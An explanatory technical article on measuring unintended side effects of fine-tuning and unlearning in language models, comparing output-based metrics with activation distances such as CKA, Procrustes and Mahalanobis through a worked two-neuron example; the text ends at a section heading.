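# Measuring collateral change to a model through distances in representation space

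## Side effects of changing a model, and two ways to look for them

Collateral change is any unintended difference between a language model before and after an edit. The edit may be fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of texts) or unlearning (training meant to remove some piece of knowledge). Researchers can look for collateral change by testing what the model does, or by recording the numbers it computes internally and measuring how far they have moved.

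Removing a model's knowledge of biology can also lower its scores in chemistry. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to strip two open models of knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. They deliberately left chemistry alone because they doubted that the safety gain would justify the loss of general ability. To measure the result, they assembled 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics, where guessing scores 25%. Zephyr-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, as intended. Its chemistry score also fell, from 44.2% to 40.5%, and that of the larger Yi-34B fell from 54.4% to 50.2%. Three older unlearning methods, which Li and colleagues ran on Zephyr-7B for comparison, lowered its chemistry score to between 35.9% and 39.6%.

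The chemistry set has only 412 questions, so a drop of 3.7 points is about fifteen answers, and the sampling error on a single score is roughly 2.4 points. Unlearning biology may harm chemistry, but it doesn't always. *FALCON* (2025), which introduces a different unlearning method, reports that Yi-6B-Chat lost more than 22 points on the hazardous questions, while its college chemistry score went from 44% to 43% and its high-school chemistry score from 47.3% to 48.8%, both changes well within the margin of error.

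The harm is obvious on subjects closer to the target. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the virology questions in MMLU, a broad benchmark of school and university subjects, fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly worse than guessing. Its average over all of MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, so a developer who checked only the average would have seen little wrong.

### What an edit does to the weights

A language model is a long calculation that depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error (the gradient), and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate controls the size of these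 changes. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on new material, such as legal documents or sample conversations.

Unlearning uses the same machinery. The developer supplies a forget set, the data whose content the model should lose, and usually a retain set, the data whose content it should keep. The crudest method, gradient ascent, runs the training step backwards on the forget set, so that those texts become less probable. Most methods add a term for protection and minimise a sum of the form

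$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}},$$

where α sets how much the retain set counts. For biology, Li and colleagues took research papers as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set.

Their method acts on activations. A model processes text through a sequence of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's representation, or its activations, at that layer. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write the representation at layer *l* as a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Unlike the weights, activations vary with the input, so a researcher comparing the original model with the edited model runs the same fixed texts, called the reference inputs, through both.

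Li and colleagues use $L_{\text{forget}}$ to push the model's activations on hazardous text towards a displaced target, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ to measure the squared distance between the edited and original models' activations on harmless text. They compute both losses at a single layer and adjust the weights of that layer and the two before it. Later studies use a variant called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), in which the displacement points in a random direction.

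### Why the effect spreads

Unlearning one fact can disrupt others because facts share weights. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) demonstrates this with the sentence "The capital of France is". A model can become less likely to complete it with "Paris" by losing the fact, the concept of a capital, or even its grasp of sentences in which an answer follows "is". The change to a layer's weights is the product of the incoming activations and the error signal passed back to the layer, and the activations for this sentence closely resemble those for the same sentence about Spain. Sondej and Yang found that unlearning Paris also pushes against Madrid, 84% as strongly. This figure compares the directions of two weight updates, so it measures pressure on the Spanish fact and does not show that the model forgot it.

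Interpretability researchers have long suspected that this kind of sharing causes side effects. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) add in *Reviving Your MNEME* that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes the damage hard to foresee. But until recently, nobody had varied the sharing while holding the data and the unlearning method fixed.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether shared representations cause collateral damage, using six small models trained on English Wikipedia. They let biology articles update only a small reserved group of weights for a share of the training steps, which ranged from none to all across the models. The larger the share, the further apart biology and the other subjects lay in the models' final-layer activations. They then unlearned biology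 from all six models and compared the damage at an equal level of forgetting. Under two of three unlearning methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on retained text as the model with ordinary training. Under the third, the advantage was only 1.3-fold, and the error bars overlapped. Chemistry, medicine and earth science, which they grouped separately as "adjacent" subjects, suffered more than the other retained subjects. The special training may have altered other properties of the models too, as the paper acknowledges, but this is still the most direct evidence that shared representations are one cause of the damage.

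### Change and damage

Collateral damage is the part of collateral change that reduces capability or makes behaviour worse. The distinction matters because measuring a change does not determine whether it is harmful. In the opening case, for example, many of the chemistry questions concern how to make, obtain or deploy chemical weapons. A developer might therefore welcome the lower score even though the edit was not meant to cause it, whereas the same drop on a high-school chemistry exam would be damage.

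In *CapTrack*, a study of what models lose in fine-tuning, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that some changes are trade-offs whose value depends on the application. In their experiments, Gemma models wrote much shorter answers after fine-tuning on legal material, which some users will dislike and others will prefer.

Unlearning adds a further complication because some loss is intended. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) defines a "knowledge hole" as a valid question that the original model answers well, that the edited model answers badly, and whose answer does not appear in the forget set. The last condition excludes knowledge that the developer meant to remove.

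### Measures taken from outputs

A behavioural metric is any measure computed from what the model puts out. Four of them recur in the evidence.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that the model answers correctly. On MMLU, it fell 1.5 percentage points, from 58.5% to 57.0%.

The perplexity ratio measures change on running text by dividing the edited model's perplexity by the original model's, so 1 means no change. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average error per token, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is in effect choosing. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, applied gradient ascent to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100 different forget sets and found average ratios of 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on other texts from the same domain and 2.42 on texts about other subjects. To check the ratio, they also tested the model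 on multiple-choice questions written from the same passages, where accuracy fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively. Both measures put the three groups of text in the same order, but on texts about other subjects perplexity more than doubled on average while accuracy fell by less than three points.

Refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. A higher rate is desirable on unsafe prompts but not on harmless ones. Thede and colleagues measured a 7.1% relative decline in how reliably Llama models refused unsafe requests after one kind of fine-tuning. After another kind, Gemma models became 54.9% less likely to attempt harmless tasks with some information missing. A single refusal rate over a mix of unsafe and harmless prompts could hide both changes.

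KL divergence compares the two models' output probabilities directly. For one next token it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p) = \sum_t p_0(t)\,\log \frac{p_0(t)}{p(t)},$$

where $p_0$ is the original model's distribution, $p$ the edited model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the edited model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then about 0.51. With the two models swapped it is about 0.37, so the order matters. KL divergence needs no answer key. It is a behavioural metric all the same, though it shares with the internal measures the drawback that a large value may mean improvement or harm.

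All four cover only the prompts that somebody chose to run. Thede and colleagues fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, rose by 0.4%, while its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) define the ripple effect of an edit as the average loss of accuracy at each distance in meaning from the target, and measure it with about 350,000 questions. For eight unlearning methods, the loss was largest close to the target and faded with distance. Researchers usually test only the forget set and a general benchmark, so they don't measure the related topics in between, where most of the damage occurs.

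Ko and colleagues looked for failures in a version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had trained to unlearn hazardous biology. Unlearning had lowered the model's MMLU score from 0.585 to 0.574. On 105 harmless questions built around keywords from the forget set, 45.7% of its answers received the lowest possible grade, while none of the original model's answers did. Ko and colleagues then trained a second model to search for prompts that made the unlearned model fail. On the resulting 75 prompts, 98.7% of answers received the lowest grade. Because the search selected prompts that had produced failures, this result shows that many varied failures exist but doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would meet one.

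Even a well-chosen test question can miss a side effect that depends on the text before it. *RA²* (2026) reports a model that, after unlearning with RMU, correctly names chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green. The model produces gibberish when the same question follows a sentence about a biosecurity review.

### Measures taken from activations

The alternative is to compare the two models' activations on the reference inputs. The simplest measure is the activation shift, the difference between the two models' activation vectors for the same input. Mahalanobis distance scales this shift by how much activations normally vary in each direction. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes distance compare whole sets of activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to test whether specific information can still be read from the activations. None of the distances needs an answer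 key, and in principle they could reveal an internal change before anyone has thought of a question that exposes it.

These measures don't by themselves show whether a change is for better or worse. Unlike an accuracy of 40% on chemistry, a CKA of 0.9 has no plain meaning until somebody ties it to an outcome. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that outputs have fixed meanings, whereas the geometry of representations takes more care to compare. For example, two sets of activations may look very different yet match exactly once one of them is rotated.

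Unlearning methods like RMU deliberately move activations on the forget set, so a large shift on hazardous text is a sign that the edit took effect, while the same shift on ordinary text would be a side effect. The training also directly penalises movement on the retain set, so a small shift on those texts is partly a result of that penalty and is weak evidence that the rest of the model is intact.

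Internal measures don't fully solve the coverage problem, because they depend on the reference inputs just as a benchmark depends on its questions. If the reference inputs include only plain biology questions, the distance may not reflect a fault that appears after a sentence about biosecurity.

### What a fair test of prediction needs

The questions for the evidence are whether the two kinds of measure disagree about the same edited model and, where they do, which one better predicts harm found later.

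Some disagreement between the two measures is expected. Klabunde and colleagues note that two models with clearly different outputs must differ in their activations at some layer, unless the last layer accounts for the whole difference, but that models with similar outputs may have quite dissimilar activations. A large distance between models with similar outputs may therefore reflect a harmless rearrangement rather than hidden damage.

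Showing that a distance predicts side effects is harder, and many reported correlations don't show it. The distance has to be tested against an outcome that wasn't used to compute it. If a researcher computes a distance on virology texts and then checks it against virology questions, the result may hold only for virology. The test also needs many edited models, because with only one, any measure that went up will appear to agree with any score that went down.

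A distance in representation space should also be compared with simpler predictors of damage. A higher learning rate usually moves activations further and also does more damage, so the distance can track damage across training runs just because both depend on how hard the developer trained the model. The learning rate is easy to look up, and KL divergence can be computed from the outputs alone. The distance is worth computing if it explains differences in damage between runs that those two don't.

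*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) comes close to this standard, although the predictor it favours is behavioural. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with varied settings, then measured KL divergence on the new task alone and forgetting on unrelated benchmarks. They also compared KL with other candidate predictors, such as the size of the weight changes. This is prediction in the statistical sense, since KL and forgetting are both measured on the finished model. Su and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the predictor may use nothing recorded after the edit and is tested on subject areas excluded from its training.

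## How the distances are computed, and what each one ignores

Running *n* reference inputs through both models gives two tables of activations at a chosen layer, $X$ for the original model and $Y$ for the edited one. Each table has *d* columns, one per neuron, and row *i* is the activation vector for input *i*, written $x_i$ in $X$ and $y_i$ in $Y$. Each measure reduces the two tables to one number and ignores some changes.

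Three kinds of change matter here. A translation adds the same vector to every row. A rotation turns all the points about the origin, written $Y = XQ$ with $Q^\top Q = I$, which also covers mirror images. A scaling multiplies every entry by the same positive number. Klabunde and colleagues argue that a measure should ignore exactly the changes that leave two representations equivalent for the purpose at hand. Rotation is often harmless, but it isn't in their example of word vectors with an axis running from "bright" to "dark".

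Several of the measures come from research on networks trained separately, in which neuron 5 of one network has no particular relation to neuron 5 of the other. The raw difference between their tables therefore means little (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023, *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*). An edited model starts as a copy of the original, so its neurons keep their places and the raw difference is meaningful. A rotation may also do harm, because later layers may still be fitted to the old coordinates.

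### Four edits to a two-neuron layer

In a simple example, a layer has two neurons, and its activations in the original model on four reference inputs are (10, 0.1), (10, −0.1), (−10, 0.1) and (−10, −0.1). The first coordinate indicates whether a text is in English or French, and the second indicates whether the statement in it is true. A frozen readout, which stands in for the rest of the model, classifies a statement as true when the second coordinate is positive. It is right on all four inputs, although the coordinate it uses is a hundred times smaller in magnitude than the other.

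Edit A adds 1 to the first coordinate of every point and leaves the second unchanged. The readout is still correct on all four points.

Edit B adds 1 to the second coordinate. All four values are now positive (1.1 or 0.9), so the readout classifies every statement as true and is right on two of the four. The information is still there, since a new readout with a threshold of 1 instead of 0 would classify all four correctly.

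Edit C sets the second coordinate to zero. This maps both (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) to (10, 0), so no readout can distinguish them afterward.

Edit D rotates everything by 90 degrees, so (10, 0.1) becomes (−0.1, 10). The old readout now responds to the language of the text and is right on two of the four. A new readout that uses the first coordinate with its sign reversed would be right on all four.

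Only edit C destroys information. B and D disrupt a readout that doesn't adapt, and A does no harm at all.

### Activation shift

Averaged over the reference inputs, the length of the activation shift is

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert y_i - x_i \rVert_2 ,$$

where the double bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length, also called the L2 norm. The shift is 1 for edit A, 1 for B, 0.1 for C and 14.1 for D. It gives the harmless edit and a disruptive one the same score, and gives its lowest score to the edit that destroys information.

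The L2 shift is sensitive to translation, rotation and scaling. It has the same units as the activations, so a layer with larger activations tends to produce larger shifts. Dividing each difference by the length of $x_i$ corrects for this and gives about 10% for A and B, 1% for C and 141% for D.

The order of averaging also affects the measured shift. Some researchers average the difference vectors before taking the length, which lets movements in opposite directions cancel. In edits C and D they cancel completely, so this version of the shift is zero for both.

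Cosine distance compares directions and disregards length:

$$d_{\cos}(x_i, y_i) = 1 - \frac{x_i^\top y_i}{\lVert x_i \rVert_2 \, \lVert y_i \rVert_2}.$$

Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. Scaling doesn't affect it, but translation and rotation do. Averaged over the four points, it is about 0.0000005 for A, 0.005 for B, 0.00005 for C and 1 for D. A now scores far lower than B, because adding 1 along the long axis barely turns a vector. C's score is still only about a hundredth of B's.

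### Mahalanobis distance

The formula for Mahalanobis distance rescales the shift before measuring its length:

$$d_M(x_i, y_i) = \sqrt{(y_i - x_i)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (y_i - x_i)} .$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the original model's activations, a *d*-by-*d* table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, as they are in the example, the formula divides the movement in each coordinate by its standard deviation, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared results.

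The standard deviations in the example are 10 and 0.1, so edit A gets 1/10 = 0.1 and edit B gets 1/0.1 = 10. This improves on the L2 shift, which could not separate A and B. Edit D gets about 100. Edit C gets only 1, because the second coordinate was always close to zero and could shrink by only one standard deviation.

Erasure is easier to overlook in larger layers. The root-mean-square Mahalanobis distance of activations from their own mean is always $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for a layer with 4,096 neurons. Erasing one principal direction of variation moves the activations by a root-mean-square distance of only 1.

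The distance also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a movement matters more when it is unusual for its direction. If the readout used the first coordinate (the language) instead of the second, edit B would be harmless and its score of 10 would be a false alarm.

Translating, rotating or scaling the edited model's activations changes the Mahalanobis distance. The distance doesn't depend on the units each neuron is measured in, so multiplying one neuron's activations by ten in both models and recomputing $\Sigma$ leaves every distance the same.

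#### Where it comes from and what people use it for

The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published the distance in 1936. In machine learning, people mostly use it to spot unusual inputs. They record the mean and covariance of a model's activations on familiar data, then use both to measure how far a new input's activation lies from the mean. In *TrustMix*, Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) use the distance by default to decide how much of a trained model's prediction to replace with a cautious fallback chosen in advance. They replace more of the prediction as the distance grows. They found that larger distances went with worse predictions on the tasks they tried.

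That finding concerns one fixed model given different inputs, so it doesn't automatically apply to research on collateral change, which alters the model and holds the inputs fixed. In Edit C, for example, each original point lies 1.41 from the mean, and after the edit each lies exactly 1 from it. A detector of unusual inputs would therefore score the damaged activations as less unusual than the healthy ones.

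Mahalanobis distance is also part of SCAR, an unlearning method for image classifiers that Bonato, Cotogni and Sabetta present in *Is Retain Set All You Need in Machine Unlearning?* SCAR stores the mean and covariance of the activations for each class. For every image to be forgotten, it finds the nearest other class by Mahalanobis distance, then trains the model to bring the image's activation closer to that class. A second loss term keeps the model's outputs on unrelated images close to the original ones. Because SCAR uses the distance as a training target for the forget set, a low value means that the intended edit has worked, but does not measure side effects.

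#### Estimating the covariance

The formula requires the inverse of $\Sigma$, and with few inputs that inverse doesn't exist. A covariance matrix estimated from *n* inputs contains at most *n* − 1 directions with any variance, and the formula divides by zero in all the others. Bonato and colleagues had about 500 images per class and 512 dimensions. Their remedy was covariance shrinkage, which adds a little artificial variance to every direction:

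$$\Sigma_s = \Sigma + \gamma_0 V_0 I + \gamma_1 V_1 (J - I).$$

$V_0$ is the average variance of a coordinate, $V_1$ the average covariance between two different coordinates, $I$ the identity matrix and $J$ a matrix of ones. The researcher chooses $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$.

The amount of shrinkage can decide the result. In the example, $V_0$ is about 50 and $V_1$ is zero. With $\gamma_0 = 0.01$, the distance for edit B falls from 10 to 1.4 and for edit C from 1 to 0.14, while A stays at 0.1. With $\gamma_0 = 1$, B falls to 0.14 and A to 0.08, which removes most of the contrast that made the measure attractive. Some shrinkage is usually necessary because small variances are the hardest to estimate and have the greatest influence on the distance. A study that doesn't report the amount leaves its distance only partly defined.

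SCAR also rescales the covariance matrix to make distances comparable between classes whose variances differ. Bonato and colleagues divide each entry by the standard deviations of its two coordinates. The resulting matrix has ones on its diagonal, so the formula no longer divides by each coordinate's own variance. In the four-point example, A and B would again get the same score.

Memory and computation are another obstacle. *Learning What to Forget* (Mohanty, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to choose which texts to remove from a training set, notes that memory grows with the square of the dimension and computation with its cube. At 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix has 16.8 million entries. The paper also cautions that no metric is guaranteed to describe the geometry of language-model representations across models, layers and tasks.

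### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance asks how well one set of activations can match the other after a rotation. The calculation first subtracts the mean from every column, which gives centred tables $X_c$ and $Y_c$. It then finds the best rotation and measures what remains:

$$P(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert X_c - Y_c Q \rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert X_c \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y_c \rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X_c^\top Y_c \rVert_*} .$$

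The subscript *F* marks the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The star marks the sum of a matrix's singular values, which researchers can use to compute the distance without searching through rotations. The distance ignores translation because the tables are centred, and ignores rotation because it is the minimum over all rotations. It still depends on scale unless the researcher first divides each centred table by its norm.

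Harvey and colleagues show that the distance is zero exactly when every pair of inputs is as far apart in one model as in the other. Edits A, B and D leave all these spacings unchanged, so their distance is 0. Edit C reduces the gap between a true and a false statement in the same language from 0.2 to 0, and its distance is 0.2.

Procrustes distance therefore ranks the destructive edit worst, but only because the other edits in this example score zero. The destructive edit's score of 0.2 is a change of 1%, since the centred table has a total size of about 20. Stretching the language coordinate by 2% would score 0.4 and leave the readout intact. In a real model, where training disturbs thousands of directions at once, harmless changes could easily hide a loss like C.

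### Linear CKA

CKA compares two models' patterns of similarity between inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare networks, and most studies use its linear version. After centring the columns, the calculation takes the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives an *n*-by-*n* table of similarities for each model, $K = X_c X_c^\top$ and $L = Y_c Y_c^\top$. CKA is the cosine between these two tables, treated as long vectors:

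$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(L^2)}} = \frac{\lVert Y_c^\top X_c \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_c^\top X_c \rVert_F \, \lVert Y_c^\top Y_c \rVert_F}.$$

The score is 1 when the patterns match and 0 when they have nothing in common. It ignores translation, rotation and scaling, so edits A, B and D all score exactly 1. Edit C scores 0.999999995, which rounds to 1 in 32-bit precision.

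This happens because CKA weights each pair of directions, one from each model, in proportion to the product of their variances, as Kornblith and colleagues show. In the example, the language direction has 10,000 times the variance of the truth direction, so it carries 100 million times the weight.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted a score that emphasises the largest directions because networks trained from different random starting points tend to agree on them. They trained ten image networks of the same design and checked whether each layer was most similar to the corresponding layer in the other networks. CKA matched the layers correctly 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the variants of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, 15.1% at most. This is good evidence that CKA can match layers across networks, but the experiment didn't test whether CKA can detect a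 small, damaging difference between a model and its edited copy.

CCA would do better on edit C. It weights every direction equally, regardless of variance, so losing one of two directions lowers its average squared correlation from 1 to 0.5 (counting the lost direction as zero). But CCA is also unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, including one that stretches different directions by different amounts. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure with this property gives the same score to every full-rank set of activations once there are at least as many neurons as inputs. Plain CCA is therefore useless for a language model with thousands of neurons per layer and a few hundred reference texts.

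Centring is easy to forget, but without it edit A scores 0.99 and the harmless edit looks far worse than the destructive one. Even a correctly calculated CKA score can be manipulated, because moving a subset of the points can change it without changing what the network does.

### Mean PCA distance

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, use it to define a summary of how far unlearning has moved a model. At each layer *l* they take the original model's two leading directions, $c_{l,1}$ and $c_{l,2}$, and measure how far the average activation has moved along them. With $\bar{x}_l$ and $\bar{y}_l$ for the average activations before and after the edit, the definition amounts to

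$$D_{\mathrm{PCA}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \sqrt{\big[(\bar{y}_l - \bar{x}_l)^\top c_{l,1}\big]^2 + \big[(\bar{y}_l - \bar{x}_l)^\top c_{l,2}\big]^2}\, ,$$

where *L* is the number of layers.

The formula depends only on the average activation, which CKA and Procrustes distance remove by centring. Edits A and B score 1 because they move the average by 1, and edits C and D score 0 because they leave it at the origin. Spreading the points, squeezing them or rotating them about their mean does not change the score.

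The score of 1 for edit B also depends on the example having only two directions. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, a direction with so little variance would not be among the top two, so a shift along it would score 0.

Xu and colleagues report mean PCA distance alongside CKA and PCA similarity, which is the cosine between the two models' leading directions. Including PCA similarity helps reveal edit D, for which it is 0. None of the three measures reveals edit C, which has a PCA distance of 0, a CKA that rounds to 1 and a PCA similarity of 1.

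Like the L2 shift, mean PCA distance depends on the scale of the activations, so it can't be compared across models. Xu and colleagues measured a distance of 9.6 on forget-set texts for Yi-6B and 1.8 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after gradient ascent at the same learning rate, although the Llama model lost more accuracy.

### Probes, old and new

The usual probe is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a label, such as "true", from an activation vector *x*:

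$$p(\text{true} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top x + b)}} .$$

The researcher fits the probe's weights *w* and offset *b* on activations with known labels, then measures its accuracy on held-out inputs.

After an edit, a researcher can either apply the probe trained on the original model to the edited model's activations or train a new probe on the edited model. The old probe tests whether the information is still in the same place and form. In the example, it behaves like the frozen readout, with four right answers for A and two each for B, C and D. The new probe tests whether the information is still available anywhere in the layer. It gives four right answers each for A, B and D, but only two for C.

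An old probe can fail even when the model still works. Fine-tuning usually changes many layers at once, so later layers may have adapted to a rotation that the old probe doesn't account for. If they had adapted perfectly to edit D, the model's outputs would be unchanged.

A successful new probe has the opposite weakness, because it shows that information exists but not whether the model uses it. *POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a study of unlearning in image models, cites earlier research in which new linear probes recovered classes that a model had supposedly forgotten. This is a warning for a developer who wants to erase something. When the loss is collateral damage, it may be reassuring, since knowledge that a probe can still find may be easy to restore, but the user of the edited model still gets the wrong answer.

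A new linear probe can compensate for translation and any invertible linear transformation, such as rotation or scaling, by using different values of *w* and *b*. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues more generally that the changes a similarity measure ignores implicitly define a family of predictors. Treating a rotated representation as unchanged makes sense if whatever uses the representation can undo the rotation, which the frozen readout in the example can't do.

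A probe needs labelled examples of something the researcher already suspects, so it loses the main advantage of distances, which require neither labels nor a guess about what changed. A linear probe may also miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. With 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred examples, it can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so high accuracy on its training data isn't evidence that the model represents the property being probed.

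### The four edits side by side

| Measure | Ignores | A: shift in large coordinate | B: shift in small coordinate | C: small coordinate erased | D: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 shift | none of the three changes | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 14.1 |
| Cosine distance | scaling | 0.0000005 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | none of the three changes | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | about 100 |
| Procrustes distance | translation, rotation | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
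| Linear CKA (1 = same) | translation, rotation, scaling | 1 | 1 | 0.999999995 | 1 |
| Mean PCA distance | anything that leaves the average in place | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Old probe | movement that stays on one side of its boundary | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| New linear probe | all invertible linear changes and translation | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Only the new probe clearly separates the edit that destroys information from the three that don't. Procrustes distance and CKA rank C last, but by margins that ordinary noise would erase. The L2 shift and Mahalanobis distance are highest for the rotation, which a new readout could undo completely.

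The example is deliberately awkward because it places the important information in the direction with the least variance. If the readout used the language coordinate instead, CKA's emphasis on high-variance directions would be appropriate, and erasing that coordinate would lower CKA almost to 0. The distances don't distinguish these cases because none of them is computed using the readout.

### Layer, token and reference inputs

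Two researchers can apply the same formula to the same pair of models and get different distances if they choose different activations to compare.

The result also depends on which layers are measured. RMU is expected to cause a large shift on hazardous text at the layer where it displaces activations, but damage may appear at other layers. Averaging over all layers, as mean PCA distance does, avoids choosing one but can dilute a large change in a single layer. If the measure isn't normalised, the layers with the largest activations also dominate the average.

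A model computes a separate vector for every token, so the distance depends on which tokens are used and how they are combined. A researcher may keep only the last token's vector, average the vectors over the text (called pooling), or treat each token as a separate row. Suppose an edit moves one token's vector by 10 units in a 100-token text and leaves the rest unchanged. The pooled vector then moves by 0.1 units. If two tokens' vectors move equally far in opposite directions, the pooled vector does not move at all. Using only the last token would miss both changes unless that token was one of those affected. Using every token keeps the detail, but neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so a thousand tokens from ten texts provide much less independent evidence than a thousand texts.

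The choice of reference inputs affects the result even more directly. If the researcher had used only the two English texts, (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), which differ only in whether the statement is true, edit C would reduce the centred table to zero. The change measured by Procrustes distance would then be 100% instead of 1%. Matched inputs can therefore reveal a loss that a varied collection hides, provided the researcher knows which contrast to test. However, with the same two texts, the language coordinate would have no variance, so without shrinkage the Mahalanobis distance for the harmless edit A would be infinite.

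For unlearning, the forget set and the retain set need separate scores. Le and colleagues compute CKA on each, and compare the edited model with the original model or with a retrained model that never had the forget set. On the retain set, high similarity is good in both comparisons. On the forget set, similarity to the original should be low and similarity to the retrained model high. They combine the two sets into a single score, the harmonic mean

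$$\mathrm{RUS} = \frac{2\,\Phi_f\,\mathrm{CKA}_r}{\Phi_f + \mathrm{CKA}_r},$$

where $\mathrm{CKA}_r$ is the similarity on the retain set. $\Phi_f$ is the forget-set similarity when the reference is the retrained model, and one minus that similarity when the reference is the original.

The retrained model is the better reference because it shows how much change the removal should cause. When the original is the reference, the score keeps rising as forget-set activations move away from it, even after they have moved further than retraining would move them. But retraining a large language model for every comparison is too expensive, so most studies compare only with the original.

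### Too few inputs for too many dimensions

When neurons far outnumber inputs, ordinary CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated data, a bias that matters greatly for language models. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) demonstrated this with tables of random numbers in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They compared one table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steadily with the number of columns, even though the tables were unrelated.

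An approximation that they quote gives a sense of the size. For two unrelated random tables with *n* rows and *d* columns each, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{d + n + 1}.$$

With 4,096 neurons, the expected CKA score for pure noise is 0.98 for 100 inputs, 0.80 for 1,000 and 0.29 for 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than there are neurons, so the bias is usually smaller. Still, a CKA of 0.98 on a hundred texts is weak evidence that an edit left a layer unchanged.

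The bias comes from the diagonals of the two similarity tables, which hold each input's dot product with itself. These entries are always positive, and in high dimensions they are much larger than the rest, so any two tables appear to agree. The debiased estimator sets both diagonals to zero, giving $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and corrects for what remains. In this version the calculation starts from the plain dot products, since the formula does its own centring. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, write it as

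$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde L \mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \tilde L\, \mathbf{1}\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is the quantity that CKA normalises. Debiased CKA is then

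$$\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}_u(L,L)}} .$$

It ranges from −1 to 1 and stayed near 0 for the random tables at every width. It doesn't help with edit C, which still scores 1 to eight decimal places, because that problem comes from how the directions are weighted, not from the number of inputs.

Murphy and colleagues also recommend shuffling the rows of one table, so that they no longer match the other, and recomputing the score as a control. When they compared image networks with magnetic recordings of brain activity, ordinary CKA was the same for shuffled and correctly matched data. The high scores were therefore no evidence of whether the network and the brain responded alike to the same picture. A researcher comparing two language models can run the same check with very little extra computation.

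The name "CKA" covers several different calculations. Cloos and colleagues found 12 variants across five published code packages. The variants differed in how they measured similarity between inputs, which estimator they used, and whether they reported a cosine or an angle. They gave widely different scores on the same pair of datasets, and no simple conversion between them worked. If one study reports a CKA of 0.9 and another reports 0.8, the difference may be due as much to the code as to the models.

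## What theory says a distance can tell about behaviour

Two models can have different activations and still produce the same outputs, although different outputs generally imply different activations. Partly because of this asymmetry, Klabunde and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't in general expect representational and behavioural measures to correlate.

### From different outputs back to different activations

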